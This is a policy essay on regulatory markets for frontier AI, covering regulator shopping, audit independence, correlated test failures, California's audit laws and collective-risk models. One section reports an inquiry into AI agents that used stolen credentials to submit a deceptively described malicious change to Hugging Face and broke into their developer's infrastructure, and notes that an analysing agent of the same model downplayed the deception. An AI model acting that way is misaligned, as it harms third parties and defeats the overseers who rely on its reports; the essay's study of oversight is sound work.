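Congress is considering a scheme close to Hadfield's. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest frontier developers to hire licensed verification organisations, which would report to federal overseers. Fortune (2026) supports the bill for much the same reason as Hadfield and Clark, that a market for oversight would attract engineers to the work. If that happened, private regulators could inspect developers better than any agency with a fixed budget.

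The government would still need some inspectors of its own. If private regulators stopped trying to restrain a race that endangered the public and every developer, a small public team could take over and slow the firms it catches. The government could also give the same deliberately flawed models to its own staff and to private regulators to see which group detects more flaws.

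## How private regulators fail, separately and together

A private regulator may miss a danger because the danger is hard to find, because the regulator would rather not find it, or because the company chose a regulator that was likely to miss it. If every regulator misses the same danger, the government has no better regulator to turn to.

### Shopping for a pass

Five equally good, honest regulators can still produce a bad result if companies can choose between them. Suppose a developer's model is unsafe and each regulator has a 60 percent chance of detecting the problem, the detection rate in the main results of *Both eyes open*. If the government assigns one regulator, the model passes 40 percent of the time. If the developer can instead ask all five for a preliminary opinion and sign with any that finds nothing, the model fails only when all five detect the problem. If the regulators'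 misses are unrelated, the model passes 64 percent of the time with two regulators to choose from and 92 percent of the time with five (1 − 0.6⁵).

Officials who audited the five regulators one by one would find nothing wrong, since none is more lenient than the others. They would find the problem only by looking at the opinions developers requested and then discarded. A simple remedy is to require regulators to report every problem they find, including problems at companies that later sign with another regulator.

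Firms can shop for a regulator even more easily when some regulators are known to be lenient. *Both eyes open* cannot test whether a common minimum standard and the threat of losing a licence are enough to prevent this, because firms in its model do not choose their regulator.

In a voluntary scheme, a developer can also choose to have no regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that developers who opt in to oversight by a government-authorised private body should get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI. The private bodies would compete on cost, methods of checking and technical standards, with safeguards against a "race to the bottom". But a developer will not sign up with a regulator whose demands cost it more than the legal protection is worth. This limits how strict the regulators can be, and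 a dangerous developer may need much more oversight than that limit allows.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to default. Bond sellers choose and pay the agencies, and before 2008 they could effectively shop for the rating they wanted. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, warns that AI audits could repeat this mistake, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

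The *Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011), from the official inquiry into the crisis, found that Moody's gave its top grade, triple-A, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. The report blamed faulty computer models, pressure from the firms that paid for ratings and the pursuit of market share, among other causes.

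*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) compares one credit rating agency's ratings with its own rules. This comparison is better evidence of bias than downgrades alone, because an honest forecaster might also have failed to predict the fall in house prices. The study covers 916 collateralised debt obligations, which bundle many debts and sell slices with different levels of risk. The agency often approved a larger triple-A slice than its main model supported, and the securities with the largest adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades. Before April 2007, 91.2 percent of the triple-A securities met only the agency's default standard for the next grade down.

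Whether competition between agencies made ratings worse is less clear. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share in corporate bond ratings, the ratings of Moody's and Standard & Poor's rose and became worse at predicting defaults. But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) argue that Fitch happened to grow in industries that differed in other ways, and they find no effect on ratings after accounting for those differences. The case against letting the seller pay is therefore stronger than the case against having several agencies.

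### When the regulator needs its customer

A regulator may fear losing a customer to a more lenient rival even if it never loses one. Suppose it has two customers, each worth 10 in future fees, and reporting a serious problem makes the customer 30 percentage points more likely to leave. Reporting then costs the regulator 3 on average. If it would lose only the vigilant payment of 1.2 for keeping quiet, it would do better not to report the problem, even if officials always found out.

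The threat of losing its licence can change this. If officials revoked the licence of a regulator that hid a problem, the regulator would lose both customers and the payment, 21.2 in total. The regulator then does better by being honest, as long as officials discover more than 14 percent of hidden problems. The figures are invented, but they suggest that the threat of losing the licence does more than the payment to keep a regulator honest when it depends on fees.

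A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when the auditor no longer depends on the company. Many industrial plants there had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's environmental regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers made several changes:

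- **Assignment:** they assigned auditors to plants at random.
- **Payment:** auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool. In the second year, their pay also depended on how accurate they were.
- **Back-checks:** independent technicians returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59 percent. They typically reported readings just below the limit. Auditors in the reformed system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, which suggests that honest reports gave managers a reason to reduce emissions.

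This is strong evidence that the usual way of hiring auditors can corrupt their reports and that a government can reduce the problem. It does not show which change helped most, because the researchers introduced most of them together. Back-checks would also be much harder for AI. A technician can put a second probe in the same chimney, but nobody has a reliable second measurement of whether a model would help a terrorist. Testing regulators with deliberately flawed models is only a partial substitute, because a regulator might find planted flaws but miss new ones.

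Random assignment would end shopping and lower the developer's chance of escape from 92 percent back to 40 percent. But it would also remove regulators' reward for working faster or more cheaply, which is the main reason for having a market. A government could keep some competition by assigning more work to regulators that do well in back-checks.

### When every regulator uses the same test

If five unsafe developers each have one assigned regulator with a detection rate of 0.6, the outcome for the group depends on whether the regulators miss the same dangers.

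| | Unrelated misses | One shared test |
|---|---|---|
| All five escape | 1% | 40% |
| At least one escapes | 92% | 40% |
| Average number that escape | 2 | 2 |

Suppose five private regulators each have a 40 percent chance of missing a danger. If their misses are unrelated, all five miss it about 1 percent of the time, and at least one misses it about 92 percent of the time. If they all use one test that detects the danger either everywhere or nowhere, all five miss it 40 percent of the time and otherwise none do. If they miss half of the dangers together in this way and their misses are unrelated for the rest, all five miss a danger about 21 percent of the time, and at least one does about 66 percent of the time.

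When one disaster would ruin everyone, a shared test is safer because it lowers the chance that at least one developer escapes detection. If each developer that escapes has an independent 50 percent risk of causing a disaster, and the regulators make the rest harmless, the chance of at least one disaster is 67 percent when the regulators' misses are unrelated and 39 percent when they share a test.

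If harm rises in proportion to the number of failures, neither percentage matters, because two developers escape on average in both cases. Sharing a test matters when several failures together do more damage than the same failures would separately. For example, a hospital can replace one faulty AI system with a competitor's, but not if every competitor's system fails in the same week. Suppose every developer that escapes goes on to fail, and harm rises with the square of the number of failures, so one failure does 1 unit of harm and five do 25. Average harm is then 5.2 units with unrelated misses and 10 with a shared test. Most of the difference comes from the chance that all five escape.

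This result, which seems to count against having several regulators when the risk is collective, assumes that each developer faces only one test. In the next table, each developer faces several different tests whose misses are unrelated, and failing any one test is enough to stop the developer.

| Tests per developer | Chance that at least one of five escapes |
|---|---|
| One | 92% |
| Two | 58% |
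| Three | 28% |
| Five | 5% |

With three or more tests per developer, varied tests do better than the single shared test. In a September 2026 letter, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators asked companies to give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety staff. Using more tests raises fees and produces more false alarms. If five tests each wrongly fail a safe model 10 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, at least one will fail it 41 percent of the time.

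A government that licenses five regulators cannot assume that their misses will be independent. The regulators may hire people with the same training, read the same research and rely on the same AI models. They may also all use the same test because the state approved it. BSA, a trade group for software companies, objects that California's plan to designate auditors could favour particular methods before the field has matured. Developers can also train their models to pass a test they know in advance. If this halved the shared test's detection rate from 0.6 to 0.3, the average number of developers that escape detection would rise from 2 to 3.5.

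When private regulators all miss the same risk, the threat to revoke one regulator's licence is also weaker, because the others that would take over its customers did no better. The three large rating agencies all misjudged mortgage securities before the financial crisis, and they remained dominant after it.

### METR's inquiry at OpenAI

The inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how much even a respected nonprofit can depend on the company it examines. Two employees of METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR took no payment but accepted free credits for OpenAI's models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that the investigators used about $400,000 worth.

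OpenAI chose the dates the inquiry could cover, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning in their private report to OpenAI, but OpenAI allowed them to publish only 30, to protect its intellectual property. They say OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions, except for removals they disclose in the report.

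The dates excluded a later episode in which agents broke into OpenAI's infrastructure. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, thinks that episode was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. OpenAI's report covers the whole two months in less depth, and the investigators did not check its claims.

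In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR's work depends on good relationships with companies. They worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, and OpenAI invited them back twice and shared more data when they asked. Nothing in their account suggests that they hid a finding. Still, a regulator with legal powers would not have had to consider whether OpenAI would let it return.

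The investigators also depended on OpenAI's technology. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text). They could not read them all, so they gave much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that the researchers warned this could weaken the investigation.

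One case shows how checks by the same model can share a fault. An attacking agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The agent that analysed the transcript did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second agent to review the case, it made the error worse by suggesting that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, since the other attacking agents had approved it.

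Wijk and colleagues did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying but cannot rule out that it did. They also point out that they could not have examined so much material in the time available without AI. Their inquiry would have been more robust if they had also used a model from another developer, though models with similar training may make similar mistakes.

METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. This lets it spot patterns that a single-company auditor would miss. In May 2026 it documented 44 incidents across several developers in which agents acted against their users' intentions. But if METR's methods miss a danger, it could go unnoticed at all five companies.

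### What California has enacted

California's two audit laws of September 2026 give the state some control over auditors, but neither requires developers to buy an audit, so auditors have no guaranteed market. SB 813 lets the Government Operations Agency designate "independent verification organisations" that have shown expertise in AI risk. AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to register, starting in 2029.

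AB 1405 addresses some of the conflicts of interest that ruined Gujarat's old system. According to Mondaq, auditors may not take a job if a financial or business interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They also may not assess their own earlier work or use anyone who, within the past 12 months, was responsible at the client for the subject of the audit. They must keep their records for ten years, and the state can strike off auditors who break the rules. But companies still choose and pay their auditors. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the lawmaker behind AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators admit they are careful because they want companies to let them back in.

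An earlier version of SB 813 had weaker safeguards for independence. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, private bodies would have certified that developers took heightened care, and each body would have audited its own independence from the industry.

Companies also keep much of the power to decide what "safe" means. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, relies on developers to design their own ways of managing risk and to disclose the evidence for them. An auditor who checks a developer against its own plan can truthfully report that the developer followed it, even if the plan is weak.

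An audit that misses a danger might still help the developer in court. Under SB 813, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from the developer's model. According to Mondaq, courts may treat the audit as a reason for leniency. That would give developers a reason to buy audits, but also to prefer auditors who find little.

### What the governor's experts recommended

On 18 September, Governor Newsom signed an order that brought forward the deadlines in both laws. The state must publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and set up the register of auditors by 1 December 2027. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) also asked for advice by 16 November on four possible changes:

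- placing verification organisations inside the laboratories of large frontier developers
- having them verify developers' safety plans and risk assessments
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, which verifiers would keep testing
- requiring developers to report more incidents in which they lose control of a model

The order raised the possibility that verification organisations would decide which standards were adequate. Developers could then have chosen a verifier for its low standards as well as its lenient inspections. The experts, who included Hadfield, instead recommended that the state set baseline standards and require independent verification throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

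Their recommendations are much closer to a regulatory market than the current laws are. The table compares the recommendations and the laws with the conditions in *Both eyes open*.

| | The model | California's current laws | The experts' proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have oversight | Every firm | Nobody | Major frontier developers |
| Who chooses the regulator | Neither side; the model matches them | The developer | Perhaps the state |
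| Who sets the standard | The model, which assumes that everyone knows what safe conduct is | Largely the developer | The state |
| What a regulator loses by missing a danger | A government payment | Nothing automatic | Nothing automatic, but it may lose its licence if it lacks expertise |

The experts want the state to license verification organisations and to revoke the licences of those that lack independence or technical skill. They also suggest that officials consider assigning the evaluations themselves, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Assignment would apply a lesson from Gujarat but depart from Hadfield's original scheme, in which companies choose between regulators. At a state hearing in October, METR employee Rif Saurous said that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies.

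How auditors are paid remains a weak point. Assigned auditors might still depend on developers' fees, whereas those in Gujarat were paid from a central pool. Siegel-Singh wants companies and governments to pool the money for evaluations, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. The experts also recommend a surcharge on audit fees to fund a public computing service. The surcharge would make every extra test more expensive, even though the state might want developers to undergo several.

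California's proposal would have verification organisations turn the state's standards into tests and give officials their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. METR had no right to give officials unredacted findings from its work at OpenAI. Letting each organisation design its own tests could also make them less likely to miss the same problems, provided that officials do not push them all towards the same method.

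Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that companies tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only because the law requires it. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements would prevent audits for show. Evidence from Gujarat partly supports both views. The law there had long required audits, but most were worthless until the researchers changed who paid the auditors and who checked their work.

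California's proposals have no legal force, and legislators cannot introduce new bills until 7 December. The main federal commitment is the voluntary White House accord that six technology companies signed on 29 September. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A signatory that dislikes its auditor's findings can stop cooperating without breaking any law, so auditors under the accord are as dependent on goodwill as METR was.

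The experts also propose a safeguard for when oversight has failed. State officials could order a developer to shut down a model at once if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model. The developer could challenge the order in court but would have to comply in the meantime. This power would be useful if a regulator found a danger and the developer refused to act, but less useful if every regulator had missed the danger, because officials would have little evidence for an order. The experts' proposal to make developers report critical incidents within 48 hours, instead of 15 days, may therefore matter as much as the shutdown power.

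## What a fuller model of systemic risk has to include

In the race model in *Both eyes open*, every unsafe firm has the same fixed chance of a disaster, and a disaster can cost the firm no more than it has gained. Firms and regulators copy one another, but nobody learns about the danger itself. These simplifications make the calculations manageable, but changing any of them can shift the model's conclusion towards more or less regulatory oversight.

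### One trigger, a threshold or a chain

In the reconstructed race with collective risk, a single disaster ruins everyone. Some dangers may instead require several failures at once, so avoiding harm would take enough careful developers rather than all of them.

Researchers study such thresholds with collective-risk games. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) divided volunteers into groups of six and gave each player €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, players kept whatever they had not contributed. If it fell short, they had a 90, 50 or 10 percent chance of losing that money, depending on the version.

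Most groups missed the target. Even at 90 percent risk, only about half reached it, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which repeated the experiment. Players contributed more when the risk was high, but many groups fell just short, so their members paid for protection they did not get. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* describes falling just short as the worst possible result.

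Missing the target was sometimes reasonable. If each of the six players pays an equal share of €20, each keeps €20. If nobody pays, each keeps an average of €4 at 90 percent risk, €20 at 50 percent and €36 at 10 percent. Considering only the players' interests, a rule that forced them to reach the target would help them at 90 percent risk, make no difference on average at 50 percent, and leave them worse off at 10 percent, where it would be overregulation.

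The threshold also changes a player's incentives. At 90 percent risk, a player whose five partners have each paid €20 does better by paying €20 and keeping the other €20 than by paying nothing and keeping €4 on average. By contrast, in the race with a speed advantage of 1.5 and a 60 percent risk, a firm gains by being unsafe even when its rival is safe. A threshold can therefore turn a dilemma into a problem of trust, which an inspector may solve by assuring each firm that the others are careful, with little need for punishment.

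This works only if everyone knows where the threshold is. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* found in experiments that uncertainty about the damage beyond a threshold had little effect on cooperation, whereas uncertainty about the threshold's location made cooperation collapse. The game above shows why. With a known target of €120, a player with €20 left saves €18 on average by paying the last euro needed. If the target could be anywhere between €100 and €140, an extra euro in that range lowers the chance of missing it by 2.5 percentage points, which on average saves the player 45 cents and the whole group €2.70. The player therefore loses money by paying, even though the group gains. Nobody knows how many careless developers the world can tolerate, so frontier AI looks more like the game with an uncertain target. *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?*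 (Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues, 2016) likewise finds that the way risk falls as contributions rise strongly affects whether cooperation is feasible.

### When risk and the cost of care change too

Santos and Pacheco (2011), in *Risk of collective failure provides an escape from the tragedy*, put the threshold game into an evolutionary model and find that players coordinate more easily in small groups, when the risk is high and the requirements are strict. In the race model, regulation was less effective with ten firms than with fifty. The two results are compatible because Santos and Pacheco vary how many players share one threshold, while the race model's test varies how many firms learn from one another. Both numbers are small in frontier AI, so the two effects work in opposite directions.

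A newer model lets the risk and the cost of care respond to behaviour. Wang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games*, draw groups of N players from a large population and let each group avoid danger if at least M of its members pay a cost c. In a group that falls short, members lose their endowment b with probability r. A payment makes a difference only if exactly M − 1 of the others also pay. If x is the share of careful players in the population, care spreads when

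**C(N − 1, M − 1) · x^(M − 1) · (1 − x)^(N − M) · rb > c**

where C(N − 1, M − 1) is the number of ways to pick M − 1 players from the other N − 1.

With the paper's figures of N = 8, M = 5 and b = 2, and when groups that fall short are certain to suffer a loss, the outcome depends on the share of players who are careful at the start. At the highest cost, 0.3, care spreads and settles at about 77 percent if that share is above about 36 percent, and otherwise dies out. At the lowest cost, 0.1, a starting share above 24 percent is enough for care to spread.

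A temporary subsidy could therefore have a permanent effect. If 30 percent of players are careful, care disappears at a cost of 0.3 but spreads if a subsidy lowers the cost to 0.1. Once more than 36 percent are careful, the government can end the subsidy and care will survive. Wang and colleagues suggest this kind of policy. In the race model, by contrast, unsafe firms return soon after regulators relax, so support has to continue.

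The calculation holds risk and cost fixed. In the full model, carelessness raises both, and higher risk also raises the cost of care. The worst state, in which nobody is careful and risk and cost are at their maximum, is always stable, because a lone careful player bears the cost while the group still misses the threshold of five careful members. Even when cooperation survives with 77 percent of players careful, about 9 percent of groups miss that threshold and lose everything.

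Wang and colleagues also find that a stricter threshold makes more players careful in the stable state, but fewer starting points lead to that state. A government that demands more could therefore get more care or none, depending on where the players start. The model assumes an infinite population and linear feedback, and neither assumption fits a handful of AI developers well.

Failures can also spread through a network. Suppose five developers use one cloud provider, and a failure passes along each link between a developer and the provider half the time. A failure at one developer then has a 25 percent chance of reaching each of the other four, so it affects two developers on average, including the first. If the provider stops failures from passing through it, the average falls to one. Making one of the other developers immune lowers it only to 1.75. In such a network, a government might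 gain more from regulating the provider than from inspecting every developer.

Mehta lists the links that a supervisor of AI would have to watch. They include shared base models, overlapping training data, cloud providers, evaluation suites, outside software tools and staff who move between companies. Nobody has measured how easily failures spread through these links.

### The average loss and the worst cases

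*Both eyes open* evaluates a policy by its average effect. By that measure, a loss of 20 in half of all years is equal to a loss of 1,000 in one year out of 100, since both average 10 a year. Banks and insurers also use expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst few percent of cases. Over the worst 5 percent of years, the average loss is 20 in the first case and 200 in the second.

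Judging the race by its worst outcomes, with a tail measure, makes safety the better choice at much lower levels of risk. In the running example, unsafe firms are four times as fast as safe ones and each runs a 50 percent risk of disaster. If a disaster destroys only that firm's output and the disasters are independent, two unsafe firms produce 400 a quarter of the time, 200 half the time and nothing the rest of the time. Their average of 200 is higher than the 100 that two safe firms produce, but the worst 5 percent of outcomes are all zero, so safety is better by the tail measure. Speed is better by that measure only when the risk is below about 16 percent, compared with 75 percent by the average.

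The tail measure is flawed because it leaves out the benefits. If a cure for cancer came with the same 50 percent risk, the worst 5 percent of outcomes would still be zero, and the measure would rule out the cure. It makes more sense as a limit on acceptable danger than as the sole aim of policy.

Viral Acharya and colleagues proposed a financial measure designed for systemic risk, called "systemic expected shortfall". It is the average amount by which a bank would fall short of its required capital when the whole banking system is short of capital. A bank that often loses money but stays healthy in a general crisis scores low.

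Applied to AI, the measure could change which developers a government inspects. One developer might have an accident in 10 percent of years, never at the same time as any other developer, while another has one in 2 percent of years, always together with the rest of the industry. If each accident costs 100, a fee based on average losses would be five times as high for the first developer as for the second, but only the second would pay a fee based on losses during an industry-wide crisis.

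Acharya and colleagues could estimate their measure from bank balance sheets and from share prices on the stock market's worst days. But Mehta points out that nobody can audit an AI developer's "capital" as accountants audit a bank's, and that no market continuously reprices the danger a developer poses. When more developers go public, share prices would help only partly, because they reflect losses to investors and not harm to anyone else.

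### Losses that nobody can undo

In the race model, a disaster destroys a prize and then the next race begins, but some people fear an AI catastrophe that would end all future races. The economist Martin Weitzman, writing about climate change in 2009, argued that the average loss from a catastrophe may have no upper limit. With little data, people cannot rule out extreme outcomes, and the probability of these outcomes may shrink more slowly than the harm grows.

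If a loss of 10 has a probability of 1 in 10, a loss of 100 has 1 in 100, a loss of 1,000 has 1 in 1,000, and so on without end, then each possible loss adds 1 to the average and the average is infinite. Statisticians call such a distribution "fat-tailed". If the probabilities for the same losses were instead 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000, 1 in a million, and so on, the average would be only about 0.11.

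Taken literally, an infinite average loss would justify giving up almost anything to reduce the danger slightly. The economists William Nordhaus and Robert Pindyck objected that this result requires not only a fat tail but also that harm to people's welfare grow without limit as they approach ruin. Pindyck added that a large but finite loss can justify strict policy even without fat tails. Infinite losses also can't guide a choice when both options carry them, as they would if fast AI development might end civilisation and slow development might leave it exposed to an engineered plague.

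The critics are right that Weitzman's result cannot serve as a rule for regulating AI, but it is still a good warning about false precision, because the average loss can depend almost entirely on outcomes that nobody has observed. Even a model built for catastrophes may exclude this problem by assumption. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), for example, allows for extreme losses but assumes that their average is finite.

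When harm is irreversible, waiting is also valuable if people can use the time to learn. Suppose a technology is equally likely to be safe, bringing a gain of 400, or dangerous, causing a loss of 300. Waiting a year reduces the gain by a quarter.

| Situation | Adopt now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| The year reveals whether the technology is safe | 50 | 150 |
| The year reveals nothing, and adoption follows anyway | 50 | 0 |
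| The year reveals the truth, but early adopters could stop after losing only 30 | 185 | 150 |

Waiting is the better choice only in the first row, where the harm is irreversible and we learn something by waiting. The race model treats every delay as a pure loss, so it underestimates the value of regulation in the first row but not in the second.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) study this choice for a technology that could transform many sectors and whose dangers society is still learning about. They find that gradual adoption is usually best, and Carpenter and colleagues quote their conclusion that adoption should be slower when "damages from a disaster are large". Faster technical progress can be a reason to adopt more slowly if the damage grows with the technology's power. This reverses a central feature of the race model, in which a larger speed advantage always strengthens the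 case for moving fast.

Delay helps if researchers can learn in the laboratory, because it gives them time to do so. If they learn mainly from use, they will learn little during a ban, and limited trials of the kind Guerreiro and colleagues propose are better. Acemoglu and Lensman's policy also requires some idea of how large the damage could be, and Carpenter and colleagues note that their model does not include a way to estimate it.

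### Danger that builds up in calm years

In the race model, a hundred races without a disaster don't change the risk in the next one. *Cognitive Debt* (Meng, 2026) explores the possibility that a calm period itself makes people less safe. The paper is a preliminary preprint and doesn't estimate the size of the effect.

In Meng's model, workers who let AI do their reasoning produce more but lose practice. Their "cognitive capital" is what they can work out and check unaided. Their "cognitive debt" is the accumulated work they produced with AI and could not reproduce or correct without it. The ratio of debt to capital, which Meng calls leverage, determines how likely a crisis is. A market dominated by a few AI systems raises the danger further.

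Workers in the model cannot see this ratio. They judge the danger by how often crises have happened, using the rule

**new belief = (1 − λ) × old belief + λ × (1 if a crisis has just happened, otherwise 0)**

where λ is the speed of learning. If λ is 0.1 and workers start by thinking that a crisis has a 30 percent chance, ten calm periods reduce their estimate to about 10 percent. They rely on AI more as a result, and the true probability rises. After a failure, pressure to keep up output may lead them to repair the damage with yet more AI. The model's ideal tax on AI use therefore rises during calm periods, when the public would see least reason for it.

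The same logic could apply to developers who relax after each harmless release, which would make the race model's cycle of lax regulation more dangerous. If danger accumulates, inspection is most useful during calm periods.

Meng's result is fragile, however. It assumes that workers learn naively, and the paper acknowledges that people who understood the process would not necessarily feel safer after a calm period. The proof that leverage keeps rising also omits the practice workers use to repay their debt, which the model includes elsewhere.

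The experiments Meng cites support only part of the mechanism. In one, professionals with a language model finished writing tasks 37 percent faster. In another, consultants using AI did worse than those without it on problems beyond its abilities. The second result is evidence of overreliance on AI in a particular task, but not of a debt that compounds for years. Experience might make AI safer, as developers find and fix faults. In that case, a government should inspect most strictly at the start and relax later.

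### A leader, its followers and foreign rivals

All firms in the race model start from the same point, but a firm with a large enough lead could take every precaution and still win. Suppose a careful developer needs 100 rounds of work and the leader has 50 left. A reckless follower that starts from nothing and works 1.5 times as fast needs 67 rounds, so a careful leader wins by 17 rounds. If recklessness makes the follower four times as fast, it needs only 25 rounds, and a careful leader loses.

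A lead can thus remove the dilemma without regulation, but a badly designed rule can bring it back. If inspection delays the leader alone by 20 rounds, the reckless follower in the slower race wins. Applying the same rule to everyone would protect the lead, which is good for safety if the leader uses it for precautions, but it would also protect the leader's market power.

Inequality also affects who pays for safety. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes a game in which players received between €20 and €60, and poorer players bore a disproportionate share of the cost. *Co-evolution of risk and cooperation in climate policies under wealth inequality* adds that countries' perception of risk is likely to change as they see what policies others adopt. Both papers are about climate, and a rich AI company may respond differently from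 a rich player or country.

What is best for one country can differ from what is best for the world. Suppose the two unsafe developers in the earlier race with collective losses, a speed advantage of 1.5 and a 60 percent risk are in different countries. If one country makes its developer safe, the chance of a disaster falls from 84 to 60 percent and the developers' combined total rises from 24 to 60. However, that country's developer ends up worse off by 12.

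The careful country still gains if its public would lose more than 50 in a disaster, because the rule lowers the chance of that loss by 24 percentage points. Anyone calculating welfare therefore has to specify which countries' firms and citizens they are counting. Mehta does not expect every country to agree on common rules, but thinks that shared minimum standards in the United States, the European Union and one other major jurisdiction would do much to discourage companies from moving somewhere more lenient.

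### Asking experts for the odds

A richer model needs more parameter values, but nobody has measured two that the existing model already uses. These are p_r, the probability that unsafe development ends in disaster, and s, the speed gained by skipping safety.

Insurers have some experience estimating losses from events that have never happened. An American government programme for terrorism insurance asked them to estimate what they would pay out if a car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT and a specified quantity of radioactive caesium exploded in Atlanta on a Tuesday morning. The scenario gave the street corner, wind speed and area of contamination.

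Carpenter and colleagues want to do the same for AI. One group writes a detailed story of a catastrophe. A separate group of underwriters, the people who price insurance, estimates how often such an event would happen and what it would cost. An agency combines and publishes the estimates, then commissions the next story. An event expected once in 500 years at a cost of $50 billion would add $100 million to the estimated annual loss.

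Keeping the writers and the underwriters apart matters because a vivid story can make an unlikely event seem probable. Underwriters who did not write the story may notice an implausible step in it and assign that step a low probability. The separation fails if the underwriters are as alarmed as the writers, and their exaggerated estimate could then lead a government to ban something useful.

The method also forces people to consider dangers that have no precedent, which is an improvement on waiting for data. But Carpenter and colleagues concede that without an actual catastrophe the estimates have "no reality check". They assume in their model that underwriters' errors in estimating losses average out to zero, and nobody can test that. The total leaves out every danger that no one has imagined and counts a danger twice if two stories describe the same event in different words.

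Even good answers would not give p_r directly, because an underwriter estimates the danger from AI as developers actually build it, whereas p_r is the danger if a firm skips its precautions. To get closer to p_r, the agency could ask about each story twice, once with the precautions and once without. This would be a modest extension, since Carpenter and colleagues already want stories to include a turning point at which someone could have prevented the disaster.

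The speed advantage may be easier to estimate. If precautions take 3 months of a 12-month project, a firm that skips them finishes in 9 months, so its speed advantage, s, is 12/9, or 1.33. A speed advantage of 4 would mean that precautions take 9 of the 12 months. In the basic model, society's threshold of 1 − 1/s equals the share of the schedule spent on precautions. Precautions that take a quarter of the time are therefore worthwhile if skipping them carries a risk above 25 percent. Developers could report the share of time they spend on precautions, though they have reasons to exaggerate it, and safety work often overlaps with work that improves the product.

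### Watching the whole industry

Mehta proposes a government clearinghouse that would collect reports from all developers and look for patterns that no single company could see. Private regulators could supply the reports, so the scheme is compatible with a regulatory market. Three scores would determine how strict the controls on each model should be:

- **Effective compute-at-risk** multiplies the computing power used in training by the model's autonomy and by its reach, meaning how many systems and users it could affect. Autonomy and reach range from 0 to 1.
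- **Cumulative red-team hours** add up the time experts have spent attacking the model, with more weight for independent testers and for deeper access.
- **The alignment robustness score**, from 0 to 1, measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

With Mehta's illustrative weights, an hour of testing with full access to the model counts five times as much as an hour of sending it ordinary queries. If the testers are equally independent, 300 hours with full access count for more than 1,000 hours of ordinary queries.

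The first score is a product, so a powerful model in complete isolation would score almost zero. But OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated when they attacked Hugging Face, so Mehta sets a minimum value for the reach of any highly capable model.

The score also measures autonomy relative to the most autonomous system in the industry, which is harder to defend. If a competitor releases a system twice as autonomous, the old leader's score falls by half, although the old leader is as dangerous as before. If every leading system became more autonomous together, each would still score 1. Mehta would add benchmark results and tests for dangerous capabilities to the industry-wide index, which should cover some of what the score leaves out.

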